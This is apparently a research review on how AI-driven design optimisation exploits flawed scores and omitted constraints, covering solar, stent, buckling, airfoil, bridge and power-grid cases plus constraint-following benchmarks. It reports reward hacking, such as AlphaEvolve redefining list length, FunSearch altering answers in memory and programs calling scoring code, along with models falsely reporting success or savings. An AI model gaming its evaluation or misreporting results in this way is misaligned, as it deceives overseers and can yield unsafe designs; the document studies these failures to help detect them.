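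The paper's text describes a box 20 m by 20 m and 10 m high, but the prompt given to the language model allows heights up to 20. The results show that the limit of 20 applied. In a box half as tall as it is wide, a design could collect at most about 1.9 times as much sunlight as the flat panel, so neither the cube's 2.24 nor the cavity's 2.30 would be possible. The 10 m figure is presumably a slip or a leftover from an earlier version.

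The text also limits panel area to 800 m², twice the area of the base, which matches none of the three searches in the table. The reported energies don't fit a 20 m box either. A flat panel 20 m across would produce about 330 kWh in the day, but the reported 1 Wh fits a panel 35 mm across, the size of the cube that Bernardi and colleagues modelled.

None of this changes the 2.9%, because light in this model behaves the same way at any scale. The effects of wind and weight do change with scale, so anyone checking a full-sized design against these constraints would first have to work out which version was meant.

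### What the patched score still omits

The score ignores wind, which pushes hard on tall walls on a roof, as well as snow, the weight of the structure and the strength of its joints. The connectivity check accepts a panel that touches its neighbour at a single corner, which an engineer would not normally count as support. It also rejects a panel mounted on a steel post, an ordinary arrangement, because it counts only panels as structure.

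The score covers one cloudless day. The Tilted Waffle's partitions lean 19° to the south, which matches the noon sun on 21 June, but in late December the noon sun in Boston is about 66° from the vertical. Brenner and colleagues say they chose a single day for illustration, which is reasonable for a demonstration, but a roof has to perform well all year.

The simulator also omits electrical losses. When part of an array is in shade, the shaded cells can drain power from the rest. Bernardi and colleagues found such losses in their models and reduced them by adding a diode to each panel. They also note that cells in taller and more complex shapes are lit less evenly, so omitting these losses favours the kind of structure the search was looking for.

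Designs that obey the physics and still fail in use are the subject of the next section.

### A list that changed the meaning of length

The solar designs exploited a model of sunlight, but a language model that writes programs can also exploit the software that scores them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve can't edit its evaluation function, but one user found that it had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length."

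In Python, a programmer can define a new type of list and choose the number returned as its length. If a score rewards long lists, a program could return a three-item list with a stated length of a million, and the evaluation function would use that number even though nobody had changed the function's code.

The AlphaEvolve team had seen many such tricks during development and collected the common patterns in a prompt for a critique agent. This agent is a language model that checks the experiment's setup for likely loopholes before the search starts. It was good at finding the common loopholes, but new exploits still appeared regularly during the runs. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The evidence comes from interviews and logs, so we can't tell from it what share of exploits the agent caught.

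Users coped by running short experiments first, looking at pictures of the results, and making the score stricter before they started a run of several days. This works well when a run takes little compute and the user can recognise a bad result on sight.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in FunSearch, as described by Alex Novikov, who worked on it. Some programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, and one found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match. Novikov thinks searching over code is probably more prone to this than searching over more restricted objects. If he is right, AutoEnergyDesign is safer in one respect, because its design is a file of switches and numbers, which can't redefine length. The design could still exploit a mistake in the simulator's physics.

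### Exploits in real hardware

Replacing the simulator with a physical test doesn't remove the problem. *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, describes a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. They used an evolutionary algorithm, with no language model, to configure real electronics into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. The score rewarded a strong 25 kHz signal that stayed steady over a two-millisecond sample.

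One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping around. The circuit was acting as a radio receiver, with its tracks as the antenna, and amplifying signals from laboratory computers that happened to stay steady during the two-millisecond sample. The test used a physical circuit, so inaccurate physics could not explain the score. The score was misleading because the sample was too short and the test assumed, without stating it, that the circuit would generate its own signal.

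In a second account, a program trained by reinforcement learning to control the plasma in a fusion reactor kept it stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the researchers not to do it again, so the researchers took those coils away from the controller and retrained it. It then worked without the strain. The fix depended on people who were watching and knew what the coils were for.

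### Does patching solve the problem?

Ordinary debugging can fix some of these problems. Someone finds an exploit, fixes it and runs the search again, and after a few rounds the score may be sound. The solar search ended with connected structures, and the fusion controller stopped straining the machine. *MadEvolve* (2026), which used language models to evolve algorithms for cosmology, describes high-scoring results that were scientifically useless because the intended analysis depends mostly on large-scale patterns. Changing the metric effectively ended the problem.

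Patching one exploit usually leaves others. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), a language model looked for ways to exploit written marking criteria, and the system added new criteria to block each exploit. After the first patch, the model found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Further repairs still helped. The honest answer scored highest on 0.1% of the affected tasks before the repairs and on 33% afterwards.

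Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained language models by reinforcement learning to score well under simulated regulations, and added a new rule to close each loophole the models found. They continued this for 100 rounds in five of the simulated settings. The best scores mostly came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating, and later ones often used the same trick, reworded to fit the latest rule. Many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism.

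The result may not carry over to engineering design, because regulations written in English are vaguer than a ray-tracer, and because the models' weights changed during training, which doesn't happen in most design loops. A defect in geometry code may have a complete fix, such as a crossing test that works at any distance, but it is much less likely that anyone could list everything that can go wrong with a structure on a roof.

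Patches can also block legitimate solutions. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a repair agent that blocked a legitimate programming function along with the real exploits. To catch such errors, another model solves the task without using exploits after each patch, and the patch is kept only if that solution still passes. The solar study's connectivity check would fail this test if the legitimate solution put a panel on a post.

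The more serious difficulty is noticing the exploit. The solar exploits were easy to notice because they produced enormous scores and panels in mid-air. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) also relies on high scores to detect exploits. On a cloud-computing task, genuine programs reached a score of about 0.01, while programs that had found and called the scoring code typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This filter would miss a cheating program that scored 0.012 and would discard a genuine program that scored above 0.015.

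*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a single hacked solution with an inflated score, if missed, can become the parent of most later candidates and make the rest of the search nearly worthless. The paper's system has a second model inspect each candidate and bars suspected hacks from becoming parents. Asking the same model to check itself looks weak, since the models that Liu and colleagues trained flagged only 37% of the loopholes they had found. A later section covers how well review by a second model works.

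Search also selects for exploits that inspectors miss. Each round of the solar cycle removed designs that looked wrong to Antigravity or the human expert, but kept any whose false advantage looked right. The winning cavity is connected, fits in the box and stays below the sunlight ceiling. It may well be a slightly better collector than the cube, but a remaining simulator error that added 3% to the score would also produce a plausible design that scored slightly better. Telling which explanation is correct requires building the cavity and testing it in sunlight.

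## How can a physically possible design score well and still be unsafe?

The solar panels floating in mid-air scored well because the simulator modelled them incorrectly. But even a simulator that computes everything correctly can give a dangerous design a high score, if the danger comes from a load, a manufacturing step or a condition of use that nobody included. Such a design is harder to spot than a floating panel because it looks like ordinary engineering.

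### A stent redesigned in 15 simulations

A stent is a small metal scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. Doctors crimp (squeeze) it onto a balloon and guide both to the narrowing. Inflating the balloon bends the stent's zigzag struts open, and they stay open after the balloon deflates. Starostina and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to redesign a magnesium stent. Magnesium alloys dissolve in the body over time, but they break after less stretching than the metals in permanent stents.

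The stretching, or strain, concentrates in 60 U-shaped bends called crowns. The score is the 90th percentile of strain across those crowns, so only the six worst exceed it. A lower score is better. To be feasible in this loop, a design must stay as wide inside as the original after expansion (with a tolerance of 0.01 mm), shorten no more than the original does (with a tolerance of 0.03 mm), use no more metal, measure at most 41 mm, and follow some geometric rules.

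The model could set about 1,650 values in the stent's CAD file. It mostly drew two or three crown shapes and copied each to a family of crowns, so 27 to 40 numbers are enough to describe a typical design. Each simulation took about two hours, and the budget of 15 simulations included one of the original stent.

The first round tested three ideas. Longer straight sections between the crowns lowered the strain by 15% but left the stent too narrow. Widening the crown tips and shortening the straight sections made the strain worse. Reshaping the edges of every crown lowered the score by 24% but made the stent shorten 0.08 mm too much. Later rounds combined the reshaped edges with longer straight sections, and the best design met every limit and lowered the score by 32%. The calls to the model cost $19.

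The gain comes from extra metal at the crown tips. The original's tips are almost a fifth narrower than its struts, so most of the bending happens there. The added metal spreads the bending over more of each crown. The strain in the single worst crown also fell by 32%, so the gain did not come from raising the strain in the six crowns that the percentile leaves out.

### What a fuller simulation found

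The loop's simulator expands the stent from its laser-cut shape. A real stent is crimped first, which bends the crowns one way before the balloon bends them the other way. The simulator leaves out crimping and this reversal of the load, as well as the blood vessel, the folds of the balloon, manufacturing tolerances and the damage that builds up inside the metal.

Dirk Steglich, who had co-developed a model of the whole deployment, used it to simulate the original stent and one redesign. The redesign, which took 39 hours to simulate, came from earlier sessions, when the researchers were still building the loop. It had lowered the loop's score by 25% but was not the best design.

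| Measure in the fuller model | Redesigned stent compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 90th percentile of crown strain | 14% lower |
| Most strained crown | 24% lower |
| Stent diameter at which the worst spot starts to fail | 16.1 mm instead of 15.2 mm |
| Damage at the worst spot, fully expanded | 63% less |
| Share of the metal past the damage threshold | 8.6% instead of 7.0% |
| Force needed for crimping | About 16% more |
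| Facing crown tips when fully crimped | They touch |

The redesign is still better on strain, which the score measured, but by 14% instead of 25%. Nobody can tell from these runs how much of the drop comes from crimping, because the fuller model also used a different magnesium alloy (ZX10) from the loop (Mg-4Y-3Gd).

The redesign lowered the stent's peak strain by spreading the strain out, which pushed more of the metal past the damage threshold. That may be worthwhile, since a stent probably breaks where strain is highest, but the score did not account for the amount of damaged metal, the crimping force, or contact between crowns.

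The table compares the redesign only with the original, and an improved stent may still not be good enough. In the fuller model, damage is the percentage of the metal's volume taken up by tiny holes, and at 0.3% the holes start to join up. The worst spot reached 1.2% in the redesign and 3.4% in the original, so both stents start to fail long before they reach their full diameter of about 23 mm. Of the alloys Steglich studied, ZX10 accumulates damage fastest, so a stent in another alloy might survive. But the loop had no constraint on damage, and we can't tell from a 32% improvement in strain whether the stent would meet one.

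The best design has not been tested with the fuller model. Its published dimensions leave about 2.1 mm between facing crown tips before crimping, compared with 2.5 mm in the original, so its tips may also touch during crimping.

### Meeting a limit without meeting its purpose

A stent shortens as it expands, and if it ends up too short, it may not cover the narrowed stretch of vessel. The original stent is 38.7 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.4%. If it were 41 mm long and still shortened by 1.33 mm, that would be 3.2%. If the limit on shortening is a percentage, a design could therefore pass by being longer, even if it shortens by just as many millimetres.

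Starostina and colleagues noticed this in early trials, when two of the model's three proposals lengthened the stent. They wrote the limit in millimetres instead, and banned percentage limits from their loop.

Tolerances create a smaller version of this problem, because a design can score well while slightly breaking a limit. In a side experiment, six language models and several classical optimisers adjusted four dimensions of a single crown, with a tolerance of 0.001 mm on how far the crown had to stay open. The best session lowered the peak strain by 22%, but none of its improved designs met the limits exactly. When the researchers removed the tolerances, the strain reduction from the best Bayesian optimisation run fell from 15% to 5%, while one language-model session kept its full 19% reduction.

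This shows that an optimiser will use a tolerance as extra room, even when engineers added it only to cover numerical noise. The thousandth of a millimetre doesn't necessarily account for the whole 22% gain, because a slightly milder design might have met the exact limits and kept most of that gain.

### The same failure without a language model

Tosca is a commercial shape optimisation program that many manufacturers use. It contains no language model. After each simulation, it moves the points on the part's surface a small distance based on the stress there.

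Starostina and colleagues ran Tosca on the original stent, also with 15 simulations. They set it to reduce the highest stress on the surfaces it could move, while keeping the amount of metal the same. It could not move the links between the stent's rings or small patches around the links and supports, and its target didn't cover those areas.

Tosca lowered its target by 39%, while strain concentrated in the fixed patches, where the most strained element reached a plastic (permanent) strain of 0.47. The laboratory data for the alloy stop at 0.18, and the simulator holds stress constant beyond that point. Even if the target had covered the patches, the simulated stress there would have stopped rising however far the metal stretched.

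Tosca's third design was its best by the score used for the language model. It scored 10% better than the original, although its most strained element was 5% worse. After that, the score gradually got worse while Tosca's own target kept improving, so an engineer who looked only at the target would have picked a worse stent.

This was one set-up with standard settings, and the researchers say an expert might do well with a different one. Tosca also did well when they started it from a design with uniform crowns that GPT-6 Astra had proposed, lowering the score by a further 14% and holding it there. The original stent was a bad starting point because it sat exactly on two of its limits and its most strained spots were next to the fixed patches.

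### Strong on paper, weak when slightly bent

The column example needed a buckling check, but adding one doesn't finish the job, because the usual buckling formulas describe a perfect structure.

A truss column consists of a few long, thin members with smaller braces between them. The whole column can buckle, or one member can buckle between two braces. As with the thin-walled column, the lightest design on paper is one where both would happen at the same load. Byskov (2004), in *Mode Interaction in Structures*, credits Thompson and Hunt with the first study of this design's weakness.

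Real members are never quite straight. As the load rises, the column bows slightly, which puts extra compression on the members along the inside of the bow. Those members bend more and become less stiff, so the column bows further. Small imperfections have fairly little effect when only the whole column or only its members buckle, but when both buckle together, the column can collapse at a load well below its calculated strength.

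A simplified version of the equations in Byskov's overview shows how quickly strength falls. Let $\Lambda$ be the load as a fraction of the perfect column's buckling load, $\xi$ the extra deflection and $e$ the size of the imperfection, in units that make the coupling between the two kinds of buckling equal to one. Then

$$(1-\Lambda)\,\xi - \xi^2 = \Lambda e.$$

This quadratic equation in $\xi$ has a solution only while $(1-\Lambda)^2 \ge 4\Lambda e$. At higher loads the column has no nearby position of balance, so it collapses. An imperfection of 0.01 reduces the column's strength by 18%, and one of 0.0001 reduces it by 2%, so making the column a hundred times straighter reduces the loss only about ninefold.

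How much strength a real column loses depends on how strongly the two kinds of buckling interact, and Byskov notes that early analyses overestimated this effect for truss columns. He also says that the "naive" design, in which both kinds of buckling occur at the same load, may still be the best one available. It can lose some strength and still carry more than an alternative of the same weight, but it is dangerous to rely on the strength calculated for a perfect structure.

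In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five aluminium panels that they had designed with optimisation software based on simple buckling theory. Different kinds of buckling interacted significantly in the final collapse of all five panels.

*Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* (2025) explains that buckling constraints affect the load an optimised structure can carry but give no rigorous control over its sensitivity to imperfections. It proposes adding constraints on how the structure behaves just after it starts to buckle. Another remedy is to include imperfections in the score. In *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025) simulated many slightly misshapen copies of each design for a small dome. Compared with maximising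 only the average buckling load, also penalising the spread cut the standard deviation by 51% but lowered the average by 35%.

The steadier dome gives up a lot of average strength. Suppose an engineer rates each dome at three standard deviations below the average load it can carry. The steadier dome then gets the higher rating only if the other dome's standard deviation is more than about 23% of its average. So the engineer has to know roughly how misshapen real domes are before she can say which design is safer.

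### An airfoil with a bump for every test

Mark Drela designed an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, by hand for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus, and later tried to improve it by numerical optimisation. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (1998), he minimised drag at a single lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift the wing produces for its size and speed. He fixed the thickness at two places, the angles at both edges and the wing's tendency to pitch.

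He reports that drag at that condition fell by 13%, though the drag figures he gives work out to 16%. The new airfoil was worse at nearly every other condition. Air flowing over such a wing separates from the surface and reattaches a little farther back, leaving a bubble that adds drag. The optimiser had added a bump to the surface to fill the bubble. The bubble is in a different place at other lift coefficients, so the bump only disturbs the flow.

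Drela then scored the airfoil at two lift coefficients, and the result had two bumps. When he used six, it had six bumps. The penalties between the tested points became smaller each time, and the six-point airfoil was slightly better than his own over part of the range, but its shape would have been difficult to build. The optimiser had solved each problem correctly. Drela blames the way he had posed the problems, a flaw he says was "not at all obvious at the outset."

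His second example, an airfoil for flight near the speed of sound, lacked an adequate structural constraint. With the thickness fixed at one point, drag fell by 40%, but the wing became thinner on either side of that point, where its main beam has to fit. When he replaced the thickness limit with a limit on bending strain across the whole beam, drag fell by 37%. The unusable wing scored only three percentage points better, so the problem would have been hard to detect from the score alone.

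Drag also rose considerably at lower speeds, because Drela had again optimised for one condition. A version scored at four speeds looked like an attractive improvement on the original. Scoring more conditions helps, but Drela concludes that the number of conditions must grow in proportion to the number of adjustable values, which takes a great deal of computation. Twenty years later, Poole, Allen and Rendall (2018), in *Comparison of Point Design and Range-Based Objectives for Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, still described minimising drag at one fixed condition as the most common version of the problem.

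The design loops described so far also test designs under a narrow range of conditions. The solar search uses one day, AutoEnergyDesign uses one year, and the stent's roughly 1,650 values are tested on one expansion. Because the stent design copies a few shapes to many crowns, it has far fewer independent values, which probably protects it from the worst effects of such narrow testing.

### A bridge that met the theory of its day

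The human designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State were also cutting cost under an incomplete list of requirements. The state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had proposed stiffening the roadway with trusses 25 feet deep, and the state asked for $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, a leading bridge designer, replaced the trusses with solid girders 8 feet deep, and the bridge cost $6.4 million to build. It opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 40 miles per hour.

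The government's investigators, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), wrote in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* that the bridge "was well designed and built to resist safely all static forces" that engineers usually considered, including wind (quoted in STRUCTURE magazine, 2022). A static force is a steady push. The investigators found no arithmetic mistake by the designers, who had checked that the bridge could withstand a steady wind but not whether wind could set it moving.

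Wind could destroy the Tacoma Narrows Bridge because its deck was extremely slender. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, the deck's depth was 1/350 of the main span and its width 1/72, an unprecedented ratio. When the deck twisted, it changed the airflow around it in a way that twisted it further, so the motion grew until the structure tore apart. Engineers call this torsional flutter, though they still disagree about parts of the explanation.

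Stiffness against twisting cost money, and no accepted check required it, so the cheaper design had less of it. Bridge engineers who have studied Eldridge's design think a bridge built to it would still be standing.

The missing requirement was an old one. Wind destroyed several light suspension bridges in the 19th century, and engineers responded with stiff, heavy decks. But the last major failure of this kind was in 1889, and the next generation attributed the old collapses to traffic and poor workmanship. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, a Columbia University professor, J. K. Finch, reviewed the record and wrote that these difficulties "had simply been forgotten." An optimiser trained or instructed by that generation would presumably have omitted the requirement too.

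### Signs of a missing constraint

An engineer can look for several warning signs in a winning design before she knows what is missing.

A design can score well with a value at or near its limit. The best stent is 0.003 mm inside the limit on its inner diameter. When the researchers rebuilt designs with struts 0.001 mm thinner, the inner diameter varied by about 0.005 mm, which is more than that margin. They also rebuilt the best design, and it still passed. Good designs often sit at a limit, so this doesn't prove a fault, but an engineer should check where the limit came from, as with the panel area in Naples.

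An unexpectedly large gain needs a physical explanation. The narrow crown tips explain the stent's gain, and the original was an openly published research design, which may have left more room for improvement than a polished commercial product. If nobody can explain a gain, it may come from violating a requirement that the score leaves out. A modest gain doesn't show that a design is safe either, since Drela's wing with too little room for its beam scored almost the same as the wing that replaced it.

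Features as small as the simulator's mesh are also suspect. Tosca comes with an example problem, a plate with a hole, whose mesh has 16 elements along a quarter of the hole's edge. When Starostina and colleagues ran it for longer than the vendor does, Tosca cut a sharp step into the edge that those elements were too coarse to represent. The peak stress was 95.5 MPa on Tosca's own mesh and 109.4 MPa on one six times finer. The stent's final corrections were also tiny, mostly bumps 0.01 to 0.02 mm high. They changed the score by less than rebuilding the same design does, so an engineer could leave them out with no measurable loss.

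Rebuilding also tests whether a result is sensitive to small changes. All four rebuilt stents scored slightly worse, consistent with the optimiser's curse. The differences were at most 0.0031, small next to the best design's total gain of 0.052, but one stent went from meeting the shortening limit to breaking it. A single small change is not always enough to test sensitivity. *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells* (2026) reports that in thin cylinders, slight changes in the shape of a defect can switch which instability starts the collapse. The strength then changes abruptly, and a bigger defect doesn't always make the cylinder weaker.

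Optimisation can also move harm to a place where nothing measures it, as Tosca did with the strain. Engineers can find it by comparing the whole part before and after optimisation, including the regions and quantities outside the score. On the stent, this comparison would have shown strain building up in the fixed patches while Tosca's target was still improving.

These checks use only what the simulator already computes. None of them would have revealed that the redesigned crowns touch during crimping, because the loop's simulator did not model crimping.

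## Do language models respect constraints that nobody wrote down?

Language models sometimes respect constraints that nobody wrote down, but an engineer can't count on it, because models still break written ones. An engineer who designs stents knows that doctors crimp them, even if the task doesn't mention it. Unlike random search, a language model has learned from a great deal of text about stents, bridges and power stations, so it might also keep to a requirement that the score leaves out. If models did this reliably, missing constraints would matter much less.

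### Telling the model that the part is a stent

Before the main stent run, Starostina and colleagues tested where the model's ideas came from. They sent GPT-6 Astra the simulation results for the original stent in a single message and asked for a better design. It proposed uniform struts 0.86 mm wide, without the narrowed crown tips, which lowered the strain score by 7.5%. Repeating the call produced the same core change. Without the table of strains for each crown, the model proposed the same kind of change, but about half as large.

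Then they gave the model the same numbers with the physics removed, using neutral names such as "p1" and "fixed points". The model moved a link away from a crown next to one of the supports. The supports are three points that the simulator holds in place so that the stent can't drift or turn, and they put loads on the nearby crowns that a real stent would not experience. The new design avoided this artefact but did not improve the score, and it shortened 66% more.

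Information about what the numbers described seems to have kept the model from treating a quirk of the simulation as a fault in the stent. Each variant was tested with a single call, so chance could explain some of the difference. Starostina and colleagues summarise similar evidence from Ruo-Qian Wang's work on calibrating engineering simulators. In that work, prompts with physical labels gave a language model a strong early lead, but the lead varied widely between runs and had disappeared after about 15 evaluations.

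The same knowledge did not stop the model from lengthening the stent to look better on the percentage limit.

At the end of the main run, the model wrote that "these simulation results are not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation." The task description never mentions fatigue, so the model supplied that requirement from what it had learned, though listing fatigue as unchecked doesn't amount to designing for it. The model also noted that the inner diameter had only 0.003 mm to spare and asked for a study of how the supports affect the results. An engineer would find these caveats useful, but they leave out crimping, which the task description also omits and which made the crown tips touch in an earlier redesign.

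### Accepting the wrong simulation

General knowledge should also help a model notice when a simulation doesn't represent the task. Starostina and colleagues tested this by asking six language models to design a metal bar made of five sections of adjustable width. The bar had to stretch as little as possible when pulled beyond its elastic range, without using more metal or resisting with less force. The best answer is a uniform bar. The models got the task in plain words and had to write everything else themselves, including the simulation, the score and the limits.

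Five of the six models did well. They simulated the actual task in ten of their eleven sessions, and found the uniform bar in nine of those. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, succeeded in one session out of nine. In five others it never got the starting design to run, partly because of a fault in how the researchers passed on error messages.

In each of the remaining three sessions, Qwen 3.5 accepted a simulation that ran but didn't measure what the task asked for, and reported success. One simulation used an elastic material although the task called for a plastic one. Another applied no pulling force, and a third produced no strain, though an engineering student would know that a bar under load has to stretch. The model had improved a stent crown in two sessions where the researchers supplied the simulation, so it could optimise a design without being able to tell whether the simulation made sense.

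A false result that looks plausible can also mislead a much stronger model. In another test, Starostina and colleagues replayed the stent run but swapped the strain results between crowns of the same kind. GPT-6 Astra then predicted 18 times which crowns would be most strained in its next designs. Fourteen predictions named crowns among the worst five in the false results, and only one named a crown among the true worst five. Nobody could fairly expect the model to spot the swap. But a simulator that omits crimping also returns plausible numbers, and a model relying on them has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

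### How an average hid a failure in power flow

Optimal power flow is the problem of choosing each generator's output so that a grid meets demand at the lowest cost. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 8 or 32 billion parameters on this problem. The test grids had 14, 30 and 118 *buses*, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The models had no solver and had to write down every generator output and bus voltage themselves.

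The basic prompt names the problem, supplies the grid data and includes some solved examples, but it doesn't state the equations. Bernier and colleagues checked whether each generator's output and each bus voltage was within its range. They also checked whether power balanced at every bus, meaning that generation minus demand equals what flows out along the lines. Bus $i$ passes if

$$\sqrt{\Delta P_i^2 + \Delta Q_i^2} \le \varepsilon,$$

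where $\Delta P_i$ is the mismatch in active power, which does useful work, $\Delta Q_i$ is the mismatch in reactive power, which supports the voltage, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.

Most models, whatever their size, passed 55–60% of all the checks combined. An answer that kept every number in range but balanced power nowhere would score about the same, so this pass rate doesn't show that the models half solved the problem. On the 14-bus grid, which has five generators, each answer faces 14 balance checks, 14 voltage checks and five generator checks, so such an answer would pass 19 of 33, or 58%. On the 30-bus grid, which has six generators, it would pass 36 of 66, or 55%.

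| Model | Buses | Generators in range | Voltages in range | Buses in balance | All checks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 14 | 100% | 100% | 0.4% | 57.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 30 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 14 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 3.9% | 58.6% |
| The same, after training on the average | 14 | 100% | 99.9% | 1.4% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 30 | 100% | 99.3% | 10.6% | 59.0% |
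| The same, after training on the average | 30 | 100% | 99.6% | 24.6% | 65.5% |

Keeping each value in range is easy because the grid data include the ranges, and almost any middling value works. Balancing power requires all the values to be consistent with one another. The models therefore met the constraints given in the input but mostly violated the physical constraints that the prompt left unstated.

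Bernier and colleagues then trained the two DeepSeek-R1 models by reinforcement learning. The reward was half a point for a correctly formatted answer plus the share of checks passed. Training more than doubled the Llama version's share of balanced buses on the 30-bus grid. On the 14-bus grid, the same model lost about two thirds of its balanced buses, but the overall average fell by less than half a percentage point, so the average alone would not have revealed the loss.

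Even in the best result, three quarters of the buses were out of balance, and a solution is usable only if every bus is balanced. The reward increases by the same amount for each additional balanced bus, with no bonus for balancing all of them. The percentages also don't show how far off the failing buses were. Bernier and colleagues suggest rewards that distinguish between the different violations.

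A second prompt with more physical detail and more emphasis on the constraints didn't help much either. In three of four comparisons, the share of passed checks rose by less than one percentage point, and in the fourth it rose by almost six.

The power flow result is weak evidence about the best models available at the end of 2026, because it came from small models working without solvers. Bernier and colleagues acknowledge that such a test partly measures how well a model does arithmetic. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), which has more than 57,000 items from nine engineering fields, reports that frontier models can be reliable supplementary tools, while models with 7–8 billion parameters do far worse.

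However, averages can hide failures in larger models too. *DeepPlanning* (2026) found that frontier models met most of the individual requirements of a travel plan, but the best of them produced a fully correct plan in only 35% of cases. If a plan has 20 independent requirements and a 95% chance of meeting each one, it has only a 36% chance of meeting them all.

### How newer models handle written constraints

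The newest models can be very good at following constraints in a self-contained problem, but performance depends heavily on the model. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026) tests planning under constraints in Bangla, and about a quarter of its problems have no valid plan. GPT-6.1 Sol gave exactly the expected answer in 98.7% of cases, and its few wrong plans more often involved a tie-break than a broken constraint. All but three of the tested configurations scored 30.9% or less, and several did worse than a program that always answers "infeasible" would.

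Engineering design has proved harder. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a set of 101 tasks from nine fields. The model designs, for example, a controller, a load-bearing structure or a circuit, and a simulation tests the design. Each task has a reference design that meets every requirement, so all the tasks are possible. A design gets a score from 0 to 100, with partial credit, and a separate pass only if it meets all the requirements.

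OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, at 34%, and GPT-4o passed 16%. None of the twelve models passed any of the analogue circuit tasks. When the models could retry with their scores and simulation logs, o3 reached almost 60% after ten rounds on a subset of 71 tasks. But such feedback contains no information about a missing constraint.

Guo and colleagues also read the failed designs of three models and labelled the errors. Violations of explicitly stated constraints made up 32% of the labels for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Arithmetic mistakes made up only 6–7%. Missing engineering knowledge was about as common as constraint violations.

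All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer results are not always comparable. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) runs GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 92 of the tasks and reports average scores that include partial credit, while *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts only passes. The power flow example shows why this difference matters. *SciDesignBench* (2026) also uses simulators to judge designs, including heat exchangers and control systems, and found that early-2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far from perfect scores.

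EngDesign doesn't directly test whether models respect unwritten constraints, because its tasks were meant to state every constraint. It used a language model to check each draft task for missing information, then worked with the contributor to fill any gaps. Its results are about written requirements, and it would be surprising if models did better on unwritten ones.

### The right pattern and the wrong total

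A model can also understand a constraint and still break it through poor arithmetic. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, asked o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash to divide a power budget among radio channels so as to send the most data. The best solution follows a rule called water-filling. If $f_i$ is the noise level of channel $i$, its power is

$$x_i = \max(\mu - f_i,\, 0),$$

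where the "water level" $\mu$ is set so that the powers add up to the budget.

With 150 channels and a budget of 60, o4-mini allocated 60.448 in one case and Gemini allocated 60.011 in another. Both answers had the right pattern. The o4-mini values shown in the paper are each about 0.0045 too high, so the model apparently set the water level slightly too high and repeated the error across roughly a hundred channels. A script could repair this answer by cutting every value by 0.74%, much as the detector-design loop trims layouts that exceed the budget.

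Performance fell as the lists got longer. With one attempt per problem, o4-mini gave valid answers in about half the cases at 90 channels, and Gemini stayed above half up to 170 channels. At larger sizes, the models often returned the wrong number of values. When Gemini was allowed up to five attempts with feedback, it gave valid answers in over 90% of cases at 200 channels.

Gemini did worse on a less familiar problem, in which it had to find the point closest to a target while satisfying an equation and several inequalities. With an equation tolerance of 0.001 and up to five attempts, it gave a valid answer in 93% of cases with 30 variables but only 13% with 60. Its valid answers were usually optimal. Guo and Bereyhi conclude that language models should propose solutions and conventional software should verify and refine them.

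*PowerAtlas* (2026) gives a similar reason to use solvers. On one problem, which involved scheduling data-centre work within a power grid's limits, frontier models produced schedules with average violations of 446 to 5,234 MWh. HiGHS, a conventional solver, passed the hourly grid and task checks on up to 40 of 40 cases within 20 seconds.

### Grid planning with a solver

When a solver does the calculations, the remaining mistakes are better evidence of the model's judgement. Konjicija and Peleš (2026), in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, connected four models to power-grid software and tested them on a synthetic 200-bus grid. In one task, they told the models to reduce generation cost by adjusting each generator's output while keeping the grid feasible. The task was a trick question because the starting point was already economical.

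Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly reported that they had found no saving. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported savings of 37% and 35%, but they had changed which generators were running, which is a different problem from adjusting the output of generators already on. A planner may be keeping an apparently unnecessary generator on as backup, and a simulation of one steady state doesn't show what the grid loses when that generator is shut down.

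The software allowed this move because its list of commands included switching generators on and off. Leaving that command out for this task would have enforced the instruction. With the command available, only two of the four models followed the written instruction.

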